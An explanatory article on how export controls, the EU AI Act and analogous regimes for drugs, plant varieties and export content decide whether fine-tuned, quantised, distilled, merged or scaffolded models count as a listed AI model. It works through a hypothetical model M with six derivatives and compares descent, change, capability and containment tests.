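# Whether fine-tuned, distilled or scaffolded AI systems inherit a listed model's status

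## What is a listed model, and what can be made from it?

A listed model is an AI model that a law, an order or a treaty annex controls, either by name or because it falls in a defined class. Anyone with a copy of the model can train it further, compress it or merge it with another model. Anyone who can only send it questions can still train a different model on its answers, which is called distillation, or build a product around it. Regulators then have to decide which of the resulting models and products count as the controlled item. A derived model is one made from another by further training, compression, merging or distillation. The term "derived system" also covers products that run on a model without altering it.

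### Models, weights and training compute

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. Given some text, the program uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word long. The program builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The layout of the calculation (how many layers, how wide, how they connect) is called the architecture. Two models with the same architecture can behave completely differently because their weights differ.

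Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random numbers. For each stretch of training text, the computer measures how badly the model predicted the next token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula approximates it:

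C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. Many models use only part of their weights for any one token, and for these N should count only the weights in use.

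Rule-makers like compute as a measure because developers can estimate it from a few known quantities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the EU's guidelines treat compute as a combined measure of model size and data size, and the Commission preferred this single number to a list of tasks or capabilities. The guidelines associate 10^23 FLOP with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would hold about 17 trillion tokens.

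### Listing by name and listing by class

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department listed two Anthropic models by name when it required a licence to export, re-export or transfer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the listing's end on 30 June. The European Union lists models by class. Its AI Act presumes that general-purpose models are "models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable ones, once their training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

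A name is the more exact tool for identifying a single file, but names belong to products, and a developer can sell one set of weights under several names. The two models on the American list were an example. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, relays Anthropic's account that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. If the department had named only one of them, it would have immediately faced the question of whether the listing covered the other as a derived system. The firm advised companies to check aliases and routing rules as well as model names, since a product may reach a model under a label that its users never see.

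A class covers models that nobody has named yet, including derived ones, if they meet the definition themselves. Whether they do can depend on how training is counted. If somebody adds a little training to a model above the EU line, the result is still above the line if the original training counts, but far below it if only the new training does. A listing can also combine a name with a class. The US order of October 2026 names a company, DeepSeek, and also covers other firms' products that use its models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

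### Three meanings of "status"

The claim that a derived model inherits a listed model's status can mean quite different things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

Status can attach to the item, as it did under the Commerce Department's licence requirement, which controlled the models themselves and required permission to move them. If a derived model inherits status in this sense, it needs a licence too, whoever made it and for whatever purpose.

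Status can also consist of duties on a person. In the AI Act the provider, whoever develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under their own name, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission also lists duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. If an altered model inherits these duties, a regulator has to find the person who owes them, a problem that doesn't arise when the law controls an item. Two people with identical weights can owe different duties, and someone who downloaded a model and altered it has no records of how the original developer trained it.

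Status can also be a presumption, under which a model counts as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. The EU's compute threshold works this way, although the Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models, and danger is inferred from that. The provider may argue that the model lacks such capabilities. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class and the extra duties end. Until then, they stay in force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Evidence can therefore release a derived model that inherits only a presumption, but not one that inherits control of the item, unless the rule allows it.

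These meanings can be combined, and the EU class combines two of them. Which meaning a drafter chooses affects how many derivatives the rule can reasonably cover. A presumption that every derivative of a listed model is dangerous burdens the derivative's maker, but the maker can rebut it. Requiring a licence for every derivative is a much heavier burden.

### Model M and its six derivatives

To compare the ways of deriving one system from another, suppose that a model M is on a list. M has 500 billion parameters, all used for every token, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5×10^11) × (10^13) = 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. Other people then make six things from M.

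| | What it is | Further training compute | Share of M's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M, fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens | 3×10^21 FLOP | 0.01% |
| B | A quantised copy of M | next to none | about 0 |
| C | A new 10-billion-parameter student, trained on 1 trillion tokens written by M | 6×10^22 FLOP | 0.2% |
| D | A merge of M with another model of the same architecture | next to none | about 0 |
| E | An agent product that calls M over the internet | none | 0 |
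| F | M, trained further on about 4 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | 40% |

Fine-tuning, which produced A, repeats the original training procedure but starts from M's finished weights instead of random numbers. The developer trains on a comparatively small set of new examples, such as medical dialogues or a company's support tickets. The architecture and the number of parameters stay the same, most weights change very little, and most of what M learned survives. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less computing power. It freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set, often less than 1% of the total, which modifies their effect. This additional set, called the adapter, can be distributed as a separate file. It contains none of M's weights but is useless without them, which makes it hard to decide how a list should treat it. Fine-tuning requires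 the weights, but customers don't need to hold them, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights on their own machines.

F came out of the same loop as A, though the amount of computing differs by a factor of 4,000. Nothing in the technique marks the point at which a modified M becomes a new model, so any line between the two has to come from the rule.

Quantisation is closer to copying. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so M takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits produces B, which takes up roughly 250 gigabytes and runs on far less hardware. The maker of B needed little beyond M's weights. The architecture and the number of parameters do not change, and behaviour changes only a little, though coarser rounding loses more accuracy. A byte-by-byte comparison of the two files would show almost no resemblance. A rule that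 defined M as one exact file would therefore not cover B, even though B can do almost everything that M can.

To merge two models, a developer combines each weight in one with the weight in the same position in the other, most simply by averaging them. This requires both sets of weights and a shared architecture. In practice, the models usually also need a shared ancestor, because models trained from separate random starting weights store the same skill in different positions, and averaging them produces mostly noise. Merging requires no training and can change every weight, but it leaves the architecture and size unchanged. Unlike the other cases, D has two parents, only one of which is on the list.

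Distillation can transfer a model's behaviour, but not its weights. The developer of C sent many prompts to M (the teacher), collected the answers and trained a new, smaller model, C (the student), to predict them. A developer with fuller access can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These contain more information than the finished text, but the text is enough. The student can have any architecture and any size (C is a fiftieth the size of M), and the process leaves M unchanged. How much of the teacher's behaviour the student acquires is an empirical question.

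A scaffold is ordinary software around a model. E's program sends M a task and reads the reply. If the reply calls for a web search or for running some code, the program does that and sends M the result, repeating this until the task is finished. It may also store notes between sessions, let M try the same problem many times, or run several copies of M at once. M's weights don't change, and E's developer has never possessed them. Even so, E may complete tasks that M would fail in a single reply. The model E uses can also change without any decision by E's developer. Greenberg Traurig warned in June that some products automatically adopt a supplier's latest model, so software that ran on an unlisted model one day could run on a listed one the next.

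Who can make each derivative depends on what making it requires. A, B, D and F start from the model's weights, while C and E need only its answers. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so without stealing them an outsider could have made counterparts of C and E from Fable 5, and perhaps of A through a paid service, but not of B or D. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, anyone with the hardware can make all six. Control of the listed model itself is also weakest in that case, because copies are already on machines that regulators cannot identify.

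### Too narrow and too wide

A list that covers only M is easy to get around. Someone who needs a licence to export M could round off its weights and export B without one. Someone barred from buying access to M could buy access to A instead. Neither would need unusual skill, and making B takes very little computation compared with training M.

A list that covered every system with any connection to M would be too broad. It would include a customer-service bot that calls M to rephrase its replies, and a student model that learned only how to sort invoices from M. Read literally, it might also include models whose developers never used M, because popular models' answers end up on web pages that become training data.

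Hugging Face, the main website on which developers publish and download open models, reports that it held more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

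These totals cover whole model families. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so the Hugging Face count averages about 330 derivatives per model. The distribution is surely very uneven, and a popular model could well have thousands. Raw totals also include many abandoned experiments, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derivative as meaningful only if it has more than five downloads, which is still a low bar.

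A large count also does not mean that most of the entries are harmless variations. The third-largest source in the Hugging Face ranking is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen. In the example's terms, a quantised build is a B. It is nearly as capable as its original, and other people make their own As from it. Developers added between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, so a regulator sorting such cases by hand would have little time for each.

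## What would make a derived system the same item as the listed one?

A regulator who cannot examine thousands of derivatives one at a time needs a general test. The test can be based on where a system came from (descent), how much it differs from the listed model (change), what it can do (capability) or what runs inside it (containment). These four criteria give conflicting results for most of M's derivatives. The conflicts come from the definitions, so better evidence about the models would not remove them.

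### Defining the tests

A system descends from a listed model M if someone made it using the weights or outputs of M, or of any model that descends from M. This definition covers chains of any length. A drafter can narrow it by counting only weights, which would exclude models distilled from M's outputs.

Under the change test, a derived model is the same item as the listed model if the distance between them is no more than a set threshold. The distance could be the compute used for further training as a share of the listed model's training compute, the average difference between corresponding weights, or the share of test questions that the two models answer differently. A derived model can be close to the listed one on one of these measures and far from it on another.

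For a capability test, the drafter specifies the ability that led to the listing and a threshold for it. Suppose a government listed M because it could break into computer systems unaided, and M completed 60% of a standard set of such tasks. If the drafter sets the threshold at M's score, any system that completes at least 60% counts as the same item, no matter who made it or how.

A system meets the containment test if running it means running the listed model's weights. The system may include its own copy of the weights or send requests to a machine that holds one. Some drafters might want to cover only systems that include their own copy.

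The table applies the tests to the six derivatives. "Yes" means that the system counts as the same item as M. The change test uses a threshold for further training compute of one third of the compute used to train M, the same share that the EU's guidelines use for modified models. Containment here requires M's exact weights. The capability column can show only what we expect.

| | Descent | Change | Capability | Containment |
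|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine-tuned) | Yes | Yes (0.01%) | Probably | Only if A is M plus an adapter |
| B (quantised) | Yes | Yes (about 0) | Almost certainly | No |
| C (distilled) | Yes, if outputs count | Unclear | Unknown | No |
| D (merged) | Yes | Yes (about 0) | Unknown | No |
| E (agent product) | No | Yes (0) | Yes, perhaps above M | Yes |
| F (trained much further) | Yes | No (40%) | Probably, perhaps above M | No |

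B should be the easy case, but a strict containment test does not cover it, and neither would a rule that named one exact file. A drafter could fix this by extending containment to anything that counts as M, but would then need another test for what counts. For example, a product that calls A contains the listed item only if A is the listed item. Containment can therefore extend a list from models to products only once it is settled which models are on the list.

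Compute is a poor measure of change for C and D. D shows no change by that measure, although averaging may have altered every weight. Read literally, the rule would also make C a barely altered M because its compute is only 0.2% of M's, even though C never had any of M's weights. A sensible drafter would apply the compute measure only to models that start from M's weights, and C would then need a different test.

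E does not meet the descent criterion because its developer wrote the software without using M's weights or answers. M stays on the list wherever it runs, but the product through which most customers use it would not be listed.

### For and against each test

Descent is a very practical test because the maker knows the answer before starting work, and the answer never changes. It also guards against abilities that nobody has found yet. If M can do something dangerous that its testers missed, anything built on its weights may be able to do it too. But the test also covers many harmless derivatives, such as the invoice-sorting student and everything later made from it, and it excludes a rival model that was trained independently and is just as dangerous. Covering harmless derivatives matters less if they inherit only a presumption than if each one needs a licence.

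A change test is closer to how people ordinarily talk about altered things, and once a rule sets the measure and the threshold, a developer can work out the result in advance. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has studied the separate question of whether training compute is a good measure. One problem with the test is that a model gets off the list by being trained past the test's threshold, and more training usually makes a model more capable. F is probably at least as dangerous as M, yet it is the only derivative in the table that the test clearly takes off the list. Unlike a list by name, a list by class can cover F again, because F's further training alone exceeds the EU's threshold.

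Capability is the criterion closest to the reason for listing any system. It would exclude the invoice-sorter and cover F. But it is an odd test of sameness, because an unrelated model with the same score also passes. In effect, it replaces a list of named models with a class defined by capability. It also requires testing every candidate afresh, and a result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone else may later get more out of the same weights than the testers did with their prompts, tools and time. Thorough testing of every new derivative of a popular model would be infeasible, and a quick automatic test would miss abilities that take effort to draw out.

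The argument for a containment test is that it covers indirect access to the listed model. Banning the sale of M to a buyer achieves little if the buyer can get the same answers through E. If the model is hosted, it is also fairly easy to establish whether a product uses it, because the model's supplier has to process every request. But a containment test does not distinguish an agent that breaks into networks from the customer-service bot, and a product's status can change whenever its supplier swaps models.

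### Many small steps

Thresholds can also miss large changes that build up over several modifications. Suppose five developers modify M in turn, each adding 30% to the total training compute of the model they receive, which keeps each of them below the one-third line. The final model's total is 1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 times M's, so the further training used about 2.7 times as much compute as M's original training.

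If we measure against M instead of the immediate parent, the total further training after each step comes to 30%, 69%, 120%, 186% and 271% of M's, so the second developer already exceeds the threshold. The first model therefore counts as the same item as M, and the second as the same item as the first, but the second does not count as the same item as M. This cannot be identity, because if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z. A threshold measures closeness, so a rule that calls the result "the same model" must specify which model the distance is measured from.

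Suppose several developers modify a listed model M in turn, and each change is too small on its own to make a new model. If change is measured from the immediate parent, the consequences depend on what status means. Under a rule that keeps unaltered items on the list, a model could stay listed long after it had ceased to resemble M. Under a rule that gives duties to whoever makes a new model, nobody in the chain would ever owe them. Measuring from M avoids both results but puts an odd burden on the second developer, who can cross the line with a modification no larger in proportion than the first developer's and needs to know what the first one did to find out.

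Total compute also keeps growing when a later change reverses an earlier one. One developer may train a model to answer in legal French and the next may train it back. Total compute would count both developers' work in full, even if the final model behaved almost exactly as M does. An ordinary distance between weights can shrink as well as grow, so five steps of at most t each leave the model somewhere between 0 and 5t from M.

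The other tests handle the chain differently. Descent passes undiminished through all five steps. Capability depends on the fifth model alone.

### The Ship of Theseus and the purpose of a rule

Plutarch tells how the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and how philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes later imagined someone building a second ship from the old planks. The five developers' cases resemble this puzzle but differ from it in two ways. First, the puzzle is about which later object is the original ship, whereas M still exists unaltered on a server, so nobody needs to ask which derivative is M. The list refers to a kind of thing, and the question is whether a derivative belongs to that kind. Second, a new plank does the same job as the old one, whereas fine-tuning leaves almost all of the model in place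 but changes what it does.

Derek Parfit's example of a club, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), fits better. A club stops meeting, and years later some of its members found one with the same name and rules. Parfit argued that whether it is the same club would be an empty question, because someone could know every fact about what happened and still have no answer.

On this view, no objective line separates a modified M from a new model. Who used whose weights, how much computing they did and what the result scores on a test are all objective facts, but no further fact settles which of them makes two models the same. The drafter therefore has to choose according to the rule's purpose. A government that lists M to keep its hacking ability from certain buyers has reason to care about capability, and about containment where products pass that ability on. If the aim is to find the person who can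 document a model's training, a change test fits better, because after enough further training that person is the modifier. A descent test suits a rule that protects the original developer's investment.

The view is persuasive about identity, but it is less useful to a drafter than it seems, because a purpose doesn't determine a numerical threshold. The aim of documenting training, for example, gives no reason to choose one third over one quarter. Developers need to know before they start which side of the line they will be on, so somebody still has to set a partly arbitrary figure and publish it.

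### Salts, esters and ethers in the drug conventions

Three older regimes faced the same problem with other goods. One of them, the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, lists substances by name and adds general clauses at the foot of its schedules. According to the United Nations' *Schedules of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961* (2024), Schedule I also covers the listed drugs' isomers (the same atoms arranged differently), esters and ethers (broadly, the drug with another group of atoms joined on through oxygen) and salts (typically formed when the drug combines with an acid). The clauses combine, so Schedule I also covers the salt of an ester. Schedule II has clauses for isomers and salts but not for esters and ethers, and Schedule IV has one only for salts.

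This test for controlled drugs depends on the kind of chemical change, not the amount. It doesn't matter whether a substance was made from the listed drug, although chemists also use the word "derivative". An ester of morphine is a controlled drug even if someone makes it from unrelated starting materials.

The drafters also had to make exceptions where a small change in structure makes a large difference. Levomethorphan is in Schedule I. Its mirror image, dextromethorphan, has the same chemical description except for a plus sign instead of a minus, but a footnote excludes it by name. Codeine is an ether of morphine, but the ethers clause excludes anything listed in another schedule, and codeine is listed in Schedule II, where the controls are lighter.

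The entry for ecgonine, a substance from which chemists can make cocaine, extends to derivatives "which are convertible to ecgonine and cocaine". A similar rule for AI would cover any derivative from which someone could readily recover the listed model's dangerous abilities, even if the derivative does not display them.

The drug conventions classify a mixture by whether it contains a listed substance. The 1971 treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (2024), defines a "preparation" to include any solution or mixture containing a listed substance, and the definition sets no minimum amount. The 1961 schedules set limits for certain weak preparations. For codeine compounded with other ingredients, the limits are 100 milligrams per dose and a concentration of 2.5% in undivided preparations. The entry for weak cocaine and morphine mixtures adds that nobody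 should be able to recover the drug by "readily applicable means" in amounts that would endanger public health.

B is the AI system most like a salt, since it has the same active content in a more convenient form. The comparison otherwise fails. A chemist can draw the ethers of a drug before anyone makes them because "ether" describes a structure, whereas "fine-tuning" describes a procedure whose results range from a harmless medical assistant to something worse than M. Listing exceptions by name is also manageable for a few mirror-image molecules, but not for hundreds of thousands of models.

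### Essentially derived plant varieties

The 1991 Act of the UPOV convention, which protects plant breeders' rights, comes closest to the AI problem because breeders, like fine-tuners, start from each other's work. Article 14(5) extends the right in a protected variety to any variety "essentially derived" from it. To qualify, the new variety must come predominantly from the initial one and keep the essential characteristics that result from the initial variety's genes. It must also be clearly distinguishable from the initial variety and conform to it in those characteristics, apart from differences that result from the act of derivation.

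So the article requires both descent from the initial variety and a limit on how much has changed. Under UPOV's non-binding guidance, *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023), a variety is predominantly derived only if it "retains almost the whole genome" of its initial variety. Similarity alone is not enough, because breeders working separately from a common stock towards the same goal can produce very similar plants. A variety with a single parent, such as one made by mutation or genome editing, automatically qualifies as predominantly derived. If a variety has two or more parents, whether it qualifies depends on how much of one parent's genome it retains, and it can have only one initial variety.

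By analogy, A, B and F would meet the requirement of predominant derivation because M is their only parent. D, an equal merge, would not. Its maker could make it qualify by repeatedly averaging it with M, which would cut the other model's share from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, then 6.25%. Plant breeders do much the same in backcrossing, where they repeatedly cross a hybrid with one of its parents. C keeps none of M's "genome" and would fall outside the rule, however closely it imitated M. Article 14(5) also has a rough counterpart to E, since it separately covers varieties whose production requires repeated use of the protected one.

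The notes also cover a chain of small steps, in which varieties A, B, C and so on to Z are each bred from the last. Z is still essentially derived from A if it meets the definition when compared with A itself. The breeder of B gets no rights over C, because a derived variety can never be an initial variety. The comparison is therefore always with A, however long the chain becomes, and this is the most useful idea in the three regimes for a list of AI models.

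The conformity condition is less helpful. UPOV sets no upper limit on the number of differences that derivation may cause, and these may include essential characteristics. Nearly every difference a fine-tuner introduces results from the fine-tuning, so the exception for such differences could leave the condition with little effect. The test would then depend mostly on the words "almost the whole genome", which have no settled meaning for weights. Fine-tuning can shift nearly all of a model's weights by tiny amounts, so observers could disagree about whether almost everything survived or almost nothing did.

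The purposes also differ. A breeder's right is private, and derived varieties are no longer subject to it once it expires, but a dangerous model does not become safer when its developer's rights lapse. The boundary of what counts as derived has also moved, without any change to the article's text. *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties*, from the Dutch plant variety board (Raad voor plantenrassen), reports that the 2023 notes came out of four years of debate and widened the protection of initial varieties.

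### Controlled content in US export law

US export law has a containment test with a percentage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, applies its rules to some foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts or software. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of those rules, a foreign product generally escapes if the controlled content makes up no more than 10% of its value, or 25% for all but a few embargoed destinations. This is the de minimis rule, and the calculation is simple:

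share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of foreign product) × 100

The values are market prices. Suppose a foreign software product worth $100,000 includes a controlled American component worth $12,000. The component's share is 12%, which is over the lower limit. If the maker adds unrelated features that raise the product's value to $130,000, the share drops to 9.2% and the product is no longer covered, even though the component hasn't changed.

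Applying this to AI would give perverse results. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, so its share of any product's price could be zero. A scaffold's developer could reduce M's share by charging more for the rest of the product. Price is at least a rough guide to an ordinary component's importance, but M may supply nearly all of E's dangerous ability while accounting for a small part of its price.

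The definition of "incorporated" matters as much as the percentage. To count as incorporated, a component must be essential to the foreign equipment, customarily included in its sale, and re-exported with it. E would probably fail the last condition, because M's weights stay on the supplier's machines. A separate sentence excludes technology and source code that a manufacturer used only to design or produce the goods. By analogy, C would also be excluded, because M was used to make C but is not part of it.

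Other provisions fill some of that gap. For certain encryption technology, BIS sets no minimum share, so any amount counts. For some engine technology, the rule extends to material that someone abroad has only "consulted". The foreign direct product rules are a descent test, covering specified goods made abroad if these are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. They usually add conditions about the destination or the buyer. They reach only one or two steps of derivation, while UPOV's test can follow a much longer chain.

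In January 2025, BIS wrote a direct product rule for AI model weights. A note extended the rule to foreign-produced weights that someone had trained further or modified by fine-tuning, quantisation or other techniques, and the rule set no percentage threshold. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing the rule. A year later the text was still in the regulations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. BIS has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

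## When does the law treat a fine-tuned or merged model as a new model?

In recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, legislators accepted that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but they did not specify when this happens or who then becomes responsible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both questions in detail. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, whether a modified model counts as new depends first on who changed it, and only then on how much they changed it.

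### Changes by the original provider

Under Section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, counts as work on the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge their own models as they go, which makes it hard to say when one model has become another.

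There is no upper limit on how much a developer can further train its own model without creating a new one. If M's developer had made F by training M on another 4 trillion tokens, F would still count as M. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists among the clarifications that the compute threshold for new models applies only to downstream actors.

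The provider must keep the model's existing file current, but doesn't have to start a new one with every update. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life. Compute used for later training counts toward the model's total. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and later uses another 3×10^24 to improve it. The total is now 1.1×10^25, so the same model now counts as one with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

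This reading of "model" also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and section 5.3 applies this grace period throughout a model's lifecycle. A provider that heavily retrained an early-2025 model in late 2026 would therefore keep the 2027 deadline. An outsider who retrained the same weights in the same way could be placing a new model on the market, which would have no grace period.

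### Changes by anyone else

Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, someone other than the original provider who alters a model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the altered model only if they make a "significant change" to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In support, the Commission cited the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

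Since few modifiers could judge for themselves what is significant, the Commission added an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the training compute used for the modification is more than a third of the training compute of the original model. With the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, and writing D′ for the number of tokens in the further training, the modification's share is:

(6 × N × D′) ÷ (6 × N × D) = D′ ÷ D

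For ordinary fine-tuning, where the modifier updates all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier meets the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For M, that means more than about 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission gives a similar reason for using a relative threshold. A given amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat people who modify large models more strictly for using the same amount of data.

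The Commission gives several reasons for expecting a significant change at this level. Authorities, and companies that build on the model, may need to know what has changed. A modification of this size also uses a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. And the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would alter the systemic risk. None of these reasons explains why the threshold should be a third in particular. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach it, calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and allows that it may change.

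It is uncertain how strictly the compute threshold applies, since the guidelines call it "indicative". Suppose the maker of A used 1 billion tokens to remove M's refusals to help with cyberattacks. Under the wording of the main test, that could well be a significant change in systemic risk, regardless of how much compute it took. Section 2.1 has a comparable indicator, 10^23 FLOP, for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. There the Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions and gives examples, but Section 3.2 has no such passage. On its question-and-answer page, the European Commission comes close to treating the indicator as the test itself, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier below that threshold probably won't be treated as a provider in practice,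 though the guidelines don't rule it out.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers of a fine-tuning service upload their examples through an API (an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's) and never hold the model's weights. It therefore isn't obvious whether the customer or the provider has modified the model.

Under a footnote to section 3.2, who counts as having modified a model is assessed case by case, and control over the model's weights may be an important factor. The developer would therefore often count as the modifier. The modified model would then belong to the original model's lifecycle, however much compute the modification used, and the developer would have to cover it in its documentation and risk assessment.

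Control of the weights seems a sensible thing to consider, because the developer can inspect the uploaded data, test the result and withdraw it, while the customer can do only some of that. The developer can object that the customer chose the data and the purpose, and that the developer may never have looked at either. Relying on control also means that two identical copies of A could have different legal positions if an outsider made one from downloaded weights and the other was made through a paid service and is still part of M.

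### What a new provider owes

Recital 109 of the Act limits the obligations of a modifier who crosses the threshold to the modification. Under section 3.2.1, the technical documentation need only describe what the modifier did, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data the modifier used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

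Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and the necessary information, do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. Someone who retrained a small open model past the threshold and released the result on those terms would need only the copyright policy and the data summary, both limited to the new data.

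The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original was a model with systemic risk. Under section 3.2.2, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so belongs to the same class. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties of that class, though it may contest the classification. Section 3.2.1 limits the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but section 3.2.2 sets no similar limit on the extra duties. That is reasonable, since nobody can test a modification separately from the model it modifies. It also means that the maker of F would have to evaluate abilities that came mostly from someone else's training.

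The original provider remains responsible for the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the provider and the organisation that modifies the model may need to comply.

### The rule applied to A, B, D and F

M took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so a third of its training compute is 10^25 FLOP. The table covers the case where outsiders made all four models and know M's training compute. For D, it covers the case where the other parent also took 3×10^25 FLOP to train and its developer trained it separately.

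| | Compute of the modification | Share of M's | Is the maker a provider? | Total compute behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine-tuned) | 3×10^21 | 0.01% | No | 3.0003×10^25 |
| B (quantised) | Next to none | About 0 | No | 3×10^25 |
| D (merged) | About 10^12 | About 0 | Probably not | 6×10^25 |
| F (trained much further) | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | Yes | 4.2×10^25 |

A falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than 3,000. B involves no training in the ordinary sense. All four models are above the systemic-risk line, but only F clearly has a new provider.

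Even F's status is uncertain, because the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If M's true figure were 3.9×10^25, at the top of that range, F's further training would be 31% of it, below the one-third threshold. If the true figure were 2.1×10^25, the share would be 57%. A modifier whose result is near a third can't be certain which side of the threshold it is on, and its choice between honest estimates could determine whether the duties apply.

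### When the original's compute is unknown

M's developer may never have published the model's training compute. Section 3.2 sets fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

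This produces an odd result for very large models. If the original model was trained with 10^27 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure becomes a provider at 3.3×10^26 FLOP, while one who doesn't know it becomes a provider at 3.3×10^24, a hundredth as much. Someone who trained the model further with 10^25 FLOP, 1% of the original compute, would have no provider duties if they knew the figure, but the full set of systemic-risk duties if they didn't.

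In general, the fallback is lower than the true threshold by a factor of C ÷ 10^25, where C is the original model's training compute. The Commission has in effect assumed the smallest original that the 10^25 presumption would cover. This cautious default stops modifiers from gaining anything by not asking how much compute the original used. But the Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 as having systemic risk, and for such a model the fallback would be too high.

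Whether modifiers learn the compute figure depends largely on the original provider. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities includes the computational resources used. The Commission's list for the separate documentation given to companies that build on the model includes its architecture, its parameters and the type and origin of its training data, but not compute. A modifier who knows the number of parameters still needs the number of training tokens to apply the formula. A provider that does not disclose details of its training run can therefore cause its customers to become regulated providers, even if nobody intended it.

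### Merges and their parents

Averaging M with a model of the same size takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 10^12 in all, which is less than a trillionth of the compute used to train either model. On a simple reading of the one-third test, merging models therefore never makes anyone a new provider.

Annex A.1 has a different rule for calculating a model's cumulative training compute, the figure used to decide whether the Act presumes systemic risk. If a developer made the model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too. The same applies to weights used as a starting point for further training, so the totals for A and F in the table include M's 3×10^25.

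Averaging two models that are each below the threshold can therefore produce a model that belongs to the class. If each took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2×10^25, and someone with an ordinary workstation could create it in minutes if the models were small enough to fit. The total is the same whether the merge weights the two models equally or 99% to 1%.

The models in a merge usually share a base model, and the annex does not address whether the compute used to train that base counts once or twice. If the two models above were both fine-tuned from a base that took 5.9×10^24 FLOP to train, with 10^23 added to each, simple addition would still give 1.2×10^25. Counting the shared base once would give 6.1×10^24, well below the threshold. Counting it once is surely the better reading, because the developers spent that compute only once.

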